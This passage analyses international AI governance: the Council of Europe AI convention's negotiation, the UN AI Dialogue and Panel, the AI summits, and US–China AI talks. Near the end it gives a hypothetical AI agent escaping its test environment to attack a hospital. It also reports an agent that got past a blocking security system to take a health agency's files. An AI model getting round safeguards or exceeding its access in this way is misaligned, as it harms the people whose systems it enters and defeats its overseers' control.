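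The January 2024 plenary ended in stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty bound private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). On the second day of the meeting, the American software industry association SIIA (2024) wrote to Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, to oppose any binding standards for industry and warn against handing regulatory power to "an unelected European body". By contrast, a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, urged the US delegation to promote provisions that matched President Biden's own AI policies.

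Negotiators settled the dispute at the last plenary, from 11 to 14 March 2024. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way consistent with the convention's purpose. It must also declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

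A company that runs a benefits system for a ministry therefore falls under the whole treaty. If the same company sells a chatbot to the public, its duties depend on what its government has declared. This arrangement is close to option B in the December draft, plus the declaration. The United States did not get a treaty limited to the public sector, because no party may ignore private companies. But "other appropriate measures" could mean anything from a detailed statute to voluntary guidance, and no court or inspectorate under the treaty can rule that a government's choice is too weak.

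By late October 2026, three signatories had declared how they will apply the convention to private actors, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's treaty record. Norway will apply the full principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so it took on few obligations beyond those already in its own law. Ukraine chose to take other measures instead.

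### What changed, and in which room

The table compares the chair's first two drafts with the texts that followed the closed sessions. The January 2023 column comes from the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), and the July entries come from the Council's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | July and December 2023 | Adopted text, 2024 |
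|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered like public bodies | Covered like public bodies | July: no distinction; December: three options | States choose how to address the risks |
| Bans | A list, including social scoring | States must be able to impose bans | July: states set up mechanisms for bans | States assess whether bans are needed |
| National security | A ground for limiting some individual rights | No specific exemption | July: exceptions that existing law allows; December: four options | States need not apply the treaty |
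| National defence | Excluded | Excluded | July: a ground for exceptions; December: exclusion proposed again | Excluded |
| Research and development | Covered | Development covered | July: exempt unless testing could affect rights | Exempt before release, with the same condition |
| Entry into force | – | Six ratifications, four from member states | July: five, three from member states | Five, three from member states |

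Some of the losses occurred outside the closed group. Schneider and the secretariat removed the list of bans in January 2023, before the group had discussed any of the substantive chapters. The first draft would also have required states to use a common method for assessing the risks of AI systems. The January 2023 plenary, with observers present, agreed to put that method in a separate, non-binding document.

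The retreat on private companies, the broad security exemption and the loss of an article on protecting health and the environment all came out of the closed sessions. That article was still in the December draft, and some participants wanted to strengthen it in January, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024). It is harder to show that secrecy caused these changes. The American threat not to sign would have carried the same weight in an open meeting, and the press reported it anyway. Secrecy mainly spared other governments from defending their concessions at home.

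### Defence and national security

The Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its mandate, so the convention's negotiators had little choice but to exclude national defence. National security was a separate question, because intelligence agencies and police can use AI against a state's own residents.

Under the most permissive of the December options, the treaty would not have limited the measures a party "determines are necessary" for its security. The final text is closer to the first option. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international human rights law and its own democratic institutions. It does not have to show that it needs the exemption in a particular case.

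Equinet (2024), a network of 48 European equality authorities, wanted the treaty to allow security exceptions only where they are provided for by law, necessary and proportionate, a test the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention already uses. Washington is not solely responsible for the weaker wording. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* links the exemptions to the European Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act, and calls them much broader than the Act's own.

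### Adopted, signed and not yet in force

The committee approved the text at its March 2024 plenary. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions then issued a statement objecting to the contents and to how the committee had examined them. CAIDP joined the statement and Equinet joined part of it, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, supported the draft on 18 April by 66 votes to none, as *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* reports. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

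The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It had ten signatories that day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, and 21 by late October 2026. The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No other signatory has ratified it.

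The treaty, the first binding one on AI, needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member of the Council, and none of its 27 states has signed separately, so those three must come from the other 19 members. So far, 15 of those 19 have signed. The threshold is far lower than the Kyoto Protocol's 55, and no single state can hold up the treaty, but more than two years after it opened for signature, it had not yet entered into force.

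### The drafters' defence and the critics' case

Schneider argued that non-state groups had shaped the project from the start, through the earlier committee and through comments on his drafts, which they could make on each new version. He said that closing some meetings was normal practice for treaties, and that delegates need to take positions "without being quoted in public". Trade and climate negotiators give the same reason for meeting privately.

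The drafters can also defend the terms. The preamble of Schneider's revised draft provided for further instruments on particular sectors, so a general treaty could be a first step. Existing human rights treaties still apply where this one does not. A stricter text might have attracted only European states, many of which already had the AI Act. *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (Lamont, 2024) recalls fears that the talks would collapse.

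Critics answer that a treaty can be too weak to be worth signing. In an open letter that CAIDP supported, more than 90 organisations and academics had demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and contain no blanket security exemptions. Equinet still believed in a binding treaty, but regretted that it lacked elements the earlier committee had agreed on: rules for private companies, clear criteria for bans, independent oversight and an effective way for people to contest decisions made with AI. In July 2023 Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) had published a joint statement objecting that the draft turned established rights into mere principles.

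The critics are right that the text requires little, and the drafters are probably right that the United States would not have signed a stronger one. It is unclear whether the signature was worth weakening the treaty. In the biosafety talks, other governments also weakened a text for exporting countries that then did not join, but importing countries could still refuse those exporters' seed. The AI convention gives its parties no comparable power over companies in countries that do not ratify. If the United States never ratifies, Europe will have gained little by weakening the treaty.

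The convention shows that like-minded governments can write law in two years, which the weapons talks have failed to do in more than ten. They managed this partly because they agreed to so little and left out China, which would have been much harder to bring into a treaty about democracy. The convention has general articles on reliability and risk management, but it is about harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, such as discrimination or manipulated elections. It sets no limits on dangerous capabilities and mostly exempts unreleased systems, including models that a laboratory trains and tests internally. Any agreement on catastrophic risk would have to cover research, security agencies and private developers, and the convention leaves governments largely free to decide what to do about all three.

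## The UN dialogue on AI and the AI summits

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is open to all 193 UN members, including the many that had no part in the Council of Europe's AI convention. Since 2023, a separate series of summits has brought American and Chinese officials together with leading AI companies. These are the broadest and most visible meetings on AI, but none has negotiated terms that bind a government or a company.

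### Eight months of talks about a mandate

In 2024 a UN report found that 118 countries took part in none of the major international initiatives on AI governance and only seven, all developed, took part in every one, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. That September, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain then led talks in New York on what the two bodies would do.

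The two ambassadors wrote a single negotiating text. Between March and July 2025 they issued a first draft and four revisions, and delegates went through the text in eight formal readings, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77 and China. Rahimi-Midani (2025) complained in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* that campaigners, academics and companies had only two sessions of a couple of hours each.

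Delegates disagreed about what the Dialogue should lead to. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes how the planned outcome became weaker during drafting. The June draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be ready before a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The July draft replaced the resolution with a declaration that governments would negotiate. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold "consultations" to agree on "common understandings". Even the resolution would not have been binding, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

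On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. Some government presumably objected, because the text changed again before adoption. One late addition concerned government nominations of experts, which the July draft, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), did not mention. Under the final text, the Secretary-General is to give them "due consideration".

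The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus, although it had wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue". At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, but it did not demand one on the AI resolution.

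### What the two bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and compare practices. Its two co-chairs write a summary, which is not binding, like a chair's statement at the WTO.

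Neither body may deal with military AI or negotiate rules. A frontier AI agreement would therefore need a new mandate, and the governments that weakened the old one would have to accept it or be outvoted. The Assembly can decide the future of both bodies during the 2027 review.

When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, the United States opposed both bodies more openly, calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and insisting on a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest.

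### Geneva, July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so about thirty UN members did not attend. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia presided. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ambassadors' preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

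The Panel presented its preliminary report on the first day. The report estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

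*The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adopting AI and treating industry as a full partner. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with a focus on capacity-building. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, said countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

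China gives up little by supporting the UN while the UN has no power to restrict Chinese laboratories. Beijing is also building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries, none of them Western, signed its founding agreement in July. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, on chips, minerals and AI supply chains. In June, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring AI growth.

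The Dialogue's outcome was a summary by its co-chairs, who observed "emerging convergence" in four areas, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four areas includes a prohibition, though according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines against social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, among other things.

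There was also less agreement on human rights than the co-chairs' summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them, though Uruguay did not when it delivered the Group of 77's statement. The scholars think access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments.

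### An earlier compromise at UNESCO

Governments had already bridged a similar divide at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, whose members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) examines how they did it, using states' written positions and recordings of their deliberations. Some governments stressed individual rights and others national sovereignty, and they argued over the text in detail.

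Natorski analyses these arguments using the French sociologist Luc Boltanski's work on how people in a dispute justify their claims to one another. The study attributes the compromise partly to existing international norms, which already combine liberal and sovereigntist principles, so the Recommendation could draw on both. It also finds that delegates resolved particular disputes by choosing wording ambiguous enough for each side to accept. The biosafety protocol's two preamble sentences on trade law were ambiguous in much the same way.

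The study covers one successful negotiation, so it cannot show whether similar wording would have produced agreement in one that failed. Agreement was also easier because the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time and the Recommendation is not binding. The Recommendation has still had some influence. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that Latin American and Caribbean countries expressly aligned themselves with it in their Santiago Declaration. But ambiguity would be more harmful in an agreement on frontier AI. A limit on training or a right to inspect a data centre needs a fixed meaning, or the parties will dispute compliance, as states have over the nuclear test ban, which does not define "explosion".

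### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Each host chooses the guests, drafts the main text and largely settles it with other governments before the meeting. Governments can decline to endorse the result without blocking it for others.

| Summit | Governments' text | Who endorsed it | Main joint promise by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
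| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperation with governments on testing models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement | Ten countries and the EU; then 27 and the EU, without China | 16 companies would publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the US and Britain refused | No new joint safety promise |
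| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Sharing data on how people use AI; testing in more languages |

Britain wanted China at the Bletchley Park summit because China had its own advanced AI developers. Chinese officials attended the first day, when Britain published the declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. On the second day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak led a smaller session of like-minded governments and companies, without China. That session produced a chair's statement, not a signed agreement, on testing new models before and after release. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* describes the Bletchley Declaration as widely considered non-binding and light-touch. The summit's more lasting contribution was commissioning an international scientific report on AI safety, which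 Bengio also led.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Leaders, mainly from G7 members, met online, and ministers from more countries met in person the next day. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse their statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 companies that made the summit's most specific promises. They promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The companies chose these thresholds themselves, and no government could enforce them. National and state laws have since done more to make such promises binding. California's SB 53, for example, now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

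France chaired the third summit, held in Paris, with India and widened the subject to jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. The United States and Britain, the two governments most closely involved in the early safety summits, refused to endorse the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text did not do enough on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance.

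In New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was still collecting endorsements for the summit's declaration on the closing day and hoped for more than 80, according to Common Dreams. That day Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) also argued that a focus on speculative risks entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The United States still endorsed the declaration, which was easy to reconcile with his speech because it was voluntary.

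American policy leaves some room for cooperation. In June, a State Department official said countries could usefully coordinate on real-world harms from AI, though not through global standards (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms,'* 2026).

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 and wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Richardson reports that the Swiss official Jorge Cancio called for realistic expectations and small, steady steps.

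The summits have become broader, and their texts have become less specific about dangerous systems. Inviting more participants may be part of the reason, but US policy also changed in the same period, and France and India chose different themes.

### Executives at the G7 table

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The hosts invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, where they discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt also joined discussions around the summit.

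Tanner and colleagues describe the invitation as unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that called for safety by design and action against AI-generated abuse material. Their texts did not mention the G7's reporting framework for AI developers, which ministers had updated in May. The declarations are political commitments, so they do not bind the companies whose executives attended the lunch.

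Governments have good reason to consult these companies, which know more than any ministry about their unreleased systems. But executives at a leaders' lunch can influence rules for their own products before most governments have heard of the proposals. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July, has a similar imbalance. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and senior executives of Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic.

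### The case for including countries without AI laboratories

The Group of 77 (2026) argued in Geneva that AI governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically advanced countries shape it. One reason is fairness, since people in countries without AI laboratories are exposed to cyberattacks, fraud and job losses caused by systems built abroad, and their governments have no authority over the developers. An agreement among the laboratories' home states might protect these people, but it might also trade away their interests, much as the 2008 farm talks left out the cotton producers.

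Including them also has practical advantages. Their regulators and researchers can report how systems fail in local languages, which developers may not test well. According to Richardson, UNICEF told a meeting in Geneva that harms to children were worse among those who do not speak English. Many countries would also need to enforce rules on stolen models, criminal use or new data centres, and governments are more likely to enforce rules they helped write. Many will need money and training first. Speakers in Geneva acknowledged that some African states sign treaties and then fail to apply them at home.

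The main objection to wider participation is that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power of the largest machines. A limit on training the most capable models could start with those two, and waiting for 193 governments would delay it. Wider participation could also shift attention away from catastrophic risk, since most governments put capacity-building first. These points give some reason to negotiate the first limits among a few countries, but much less reason to deny other countries information, a chance to comment, and help in return for their cooperation.

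An invitation alone provides none of these. African delegates in Geneva complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings, and the resolution leaves travel support to voluntary donations. Even so, the Dialogue gives small states a hearing they lacked in Évian, and the Panel gives every government the same evidence to argue from, which most could not produce themselves.

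The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must then lead the consultations on "common understandings". Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants did not expect the General Assembly to achieve much of substance in autumn 2026 unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

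## The US–China talks on advanced AI

The UN Dialogue is open to every government, but the United States and China have done their most specific AI diplomacy with each other. During 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says their presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No other government took part, and the official texts from September describe the dialogue and the channel in only a few sentences.

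### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to Chinese state television's *中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026). American officials called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese description was similar. But the meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the stalemate to the make-up of the delegations and want senior officials to bring technical experts with them.

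Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement had no legal force and no means of checking compliance. Neither side conceded much, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Formal talks on AI then stopped for about two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

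### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. Bessent described the planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

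The two governments meant different things even when they used the same terms. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mentions a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and then lists deals for workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two sides' summaries and concludes that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

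Guo announced only an agreement to talk, although some news aggregators reported in May and June that the two countries had signed an AI "pact" or "framework". On 21 July, Reuters reported that officials had still not set dates for a first meeting but expected to hold it before Xi's September visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

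Chinese commentators suspected that the United States wanted the talks because it was losing its lead. Asia Times (2026) reports that they pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced. Events in November supported this prediction but don't show that the commentators were right about the American motive.

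### New York, 20 September

The first session was part of a trade negotiation. Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on economic policy, in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before the state dinner in Washington. They discussed a channel for communicating about AI, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes AI as one of the subjects of the economic and trade consultations.

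On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. The same round covered tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils, and an extension of the tariff truce reached in Kuala Lumpur, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Counting this as the first dialogue leaves out the 2024 talks in Geneva, which diplomats had organised separately. It also explains why both governments soon referred to the "next" exchange when announcing a dialogue that sounded new.

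A Chinese participant told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state media, that the talks' schedule had been very tight and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

### Washington, 23 to 25 September

After Xi's state visit ended on a Friday, each government issued its own account. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late that night, and the Chinese account followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

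| Subject | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
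| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that negotiators probably settled most of the wording together. Neither text names a specific day. An October session would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, and a December session would meet neither. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gives November for the next round.

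The difference in names could matter more. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, so a reader could take the White House text to cover only machines that do not yet exist. But Trump was using the phrase as a new name for all AI, and on 29 September he signed an order requiring the US government to adopt it, according to CCTV News. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. However, the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text, and Chinese media still used it two months later. This does little harm in a political statement, but treaty negotiators would have to define the term, or the parties could argue over which systems it covered.

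At the same summit, the leaders also extended the trade truce by two months and continued work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Chinese officials announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. That memorandum is separate from the AI channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also lists AI alongside other items, including rare earths and coal.

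Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sat at the main table at Xi's state dinner during the visit. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, said that he and others had discussed a mechanism like a "red telephone". There is no sign, however, that American companies wrote any of the text.

On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

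### Shenzhen, 19 November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next summit. He said the two countries would keep competing in AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would use the talks in Shenzhen to share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts.

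Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he describes the commitment in two ways. One is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, since an army could comply with it while letting drones choose individual targets during an operation that a general had ordered.

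Both versions go further than the Lima commitment to human control, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Biden's and Xi's governments each included that commitment in their official summaries, whereas the Reuters report relies on an interview with one minister and cites no joint text. Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards" without describing them.

His interview took place on the last day of the weapons conference in Geneva, where the United States had argued for a voluntary document. The Shenzhen understanding fits that position well. It commits the United States to something like the human control other governments wanted, but only towards China and without a treaty.

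Reports of a broader deal are less well supported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports that the presidents had agreed to maintain the trade truce, but two days later Reuters described that as still undecided, so BigGo's account of the AI talks needs stronger support.

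### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no confirmation that the talks planned for November took place. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they were still to come. In the Reuters interview, Bessent described what the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen but did not mention a separate session of officials. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November.

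The presidents' conversation may have replaced the dialogue. Bessent had presented Shenzhen as the occasion to advance it, and officials from both sides were there. But leaders at a summit have little time to compare ways of testing models, and neither government appears to have published results on the questions left over from September. The two governments may also have held the session privately, since neither had promised to announce it.

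### Trade officials in charge, and new chip controls

In 2024, staff from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. In 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, who already met regularly about tariffs, took over the work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel during the meetings before the Washington summit.

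This route had clear advantages. Bessent and He had direct access to their presidents, an established series of meetings, and summits that served as deadlines. They could also offer each other concessions on other subjects, which the autonomous weapons negotiators in Geneva could not. After two years without formal talks, the trade consultations produced an announcement within a week of the first session.

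The main drawback is that AI safety now depends on the wider US–China economic relationship. In Yaoundé, WTO members lost a reform plan because they had tied it to digital duties. Washington and Beijing have not formally made the AI dialogue conditional on a tariff deal, but the same people handle both, and a quarrel about one could easily lead them to cancel a meeting about the other.

On Monday 16 November, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions cover chips in data centres abroad, because Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent time on them there. The measures therefore also affect data centre operators in countries that are not part of the talks.

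The summit went ahead three days later, and the presidents talked about AI despite the restrictions. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the November session was postponed, the chip measures may be the reason, but there is no direct evidence for this, and preparation had already been short in September.

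Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, is still the most advanced AI chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Bessent said that these companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and that he thought they were probably many years behind. In July, the commentators in Asia Times had predicted this shift to domestic chips, though they expected it to succeed. If the shift succeeds, the United States will have less influence over Chinese AI development, and an agreement on safety will matter more.

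Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have disagreed about chip restrictions, though Bessent played this down after the summit. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder how much control Bessent has over the policy that Beijing cares about most. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI dialogue. That might protect the dialogue from the dispute over them, but it would not remove each country's suspicion that the other wants safety rules mainly to slow it down.

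### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese security officers would see an intrusion from American servers and could not easily tell whether a government had ordered it. A quick American message explaining that the agent was out of control, with details to help the hospital block it, could prevent retaliation. China could use the same channel to warn the United States about a Chinese model on American networks.

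Some recent incidents resemble this example. According to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent was collecting medical data in June when an Australian government health agency's security system blocked it. The agent found another way into the agency's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly in September. The same report cites a CNN story about an intelligence error in which a chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces had begun preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence.

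It is unclear whether either incident should be reported through the channel. The first harmed Australia, which is not a party to it. Reporting the second would have required the Pentagon to tell its main rival about a weakness in its intelligence work. Berkowitz notes that the announcement did not specify what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. As of mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes.

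According to a Chinese commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, the two sides still need to agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice. China has supported this at the UN, although its channel with Washington is closed to everyone else.

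It is also unclear whether the channel already exists. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television around the start of October that he understood it had begun operating. But in November Bessent still described it as something to be created at the Shenzhen talks. Both statements would be true if officials exchanged telephone numbers in September without agreeing on a procedure, which may be what happened.

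The published texts on the AI channel contain nothing comparable to the detail in the agreement that set up the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow signed that memorandum in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the link opened in August. It was an encrypted telegraph connection, never a telephone. The memorandum's annex specified the cable route, the equipment at each end and the division of costs.

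Staffing will be harder too, because the hotline's operators only had to translate and pass on a leader's message. Someone receiving an AI alert would need to understand what the model had done, judge whether the account was credible, and reach the agencies that could respond. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from June 2026, argues that neither government has an institution combining technical evaluation, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. Finance ministries lack most of these, though they can borrow experts.

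### What neither government has promised

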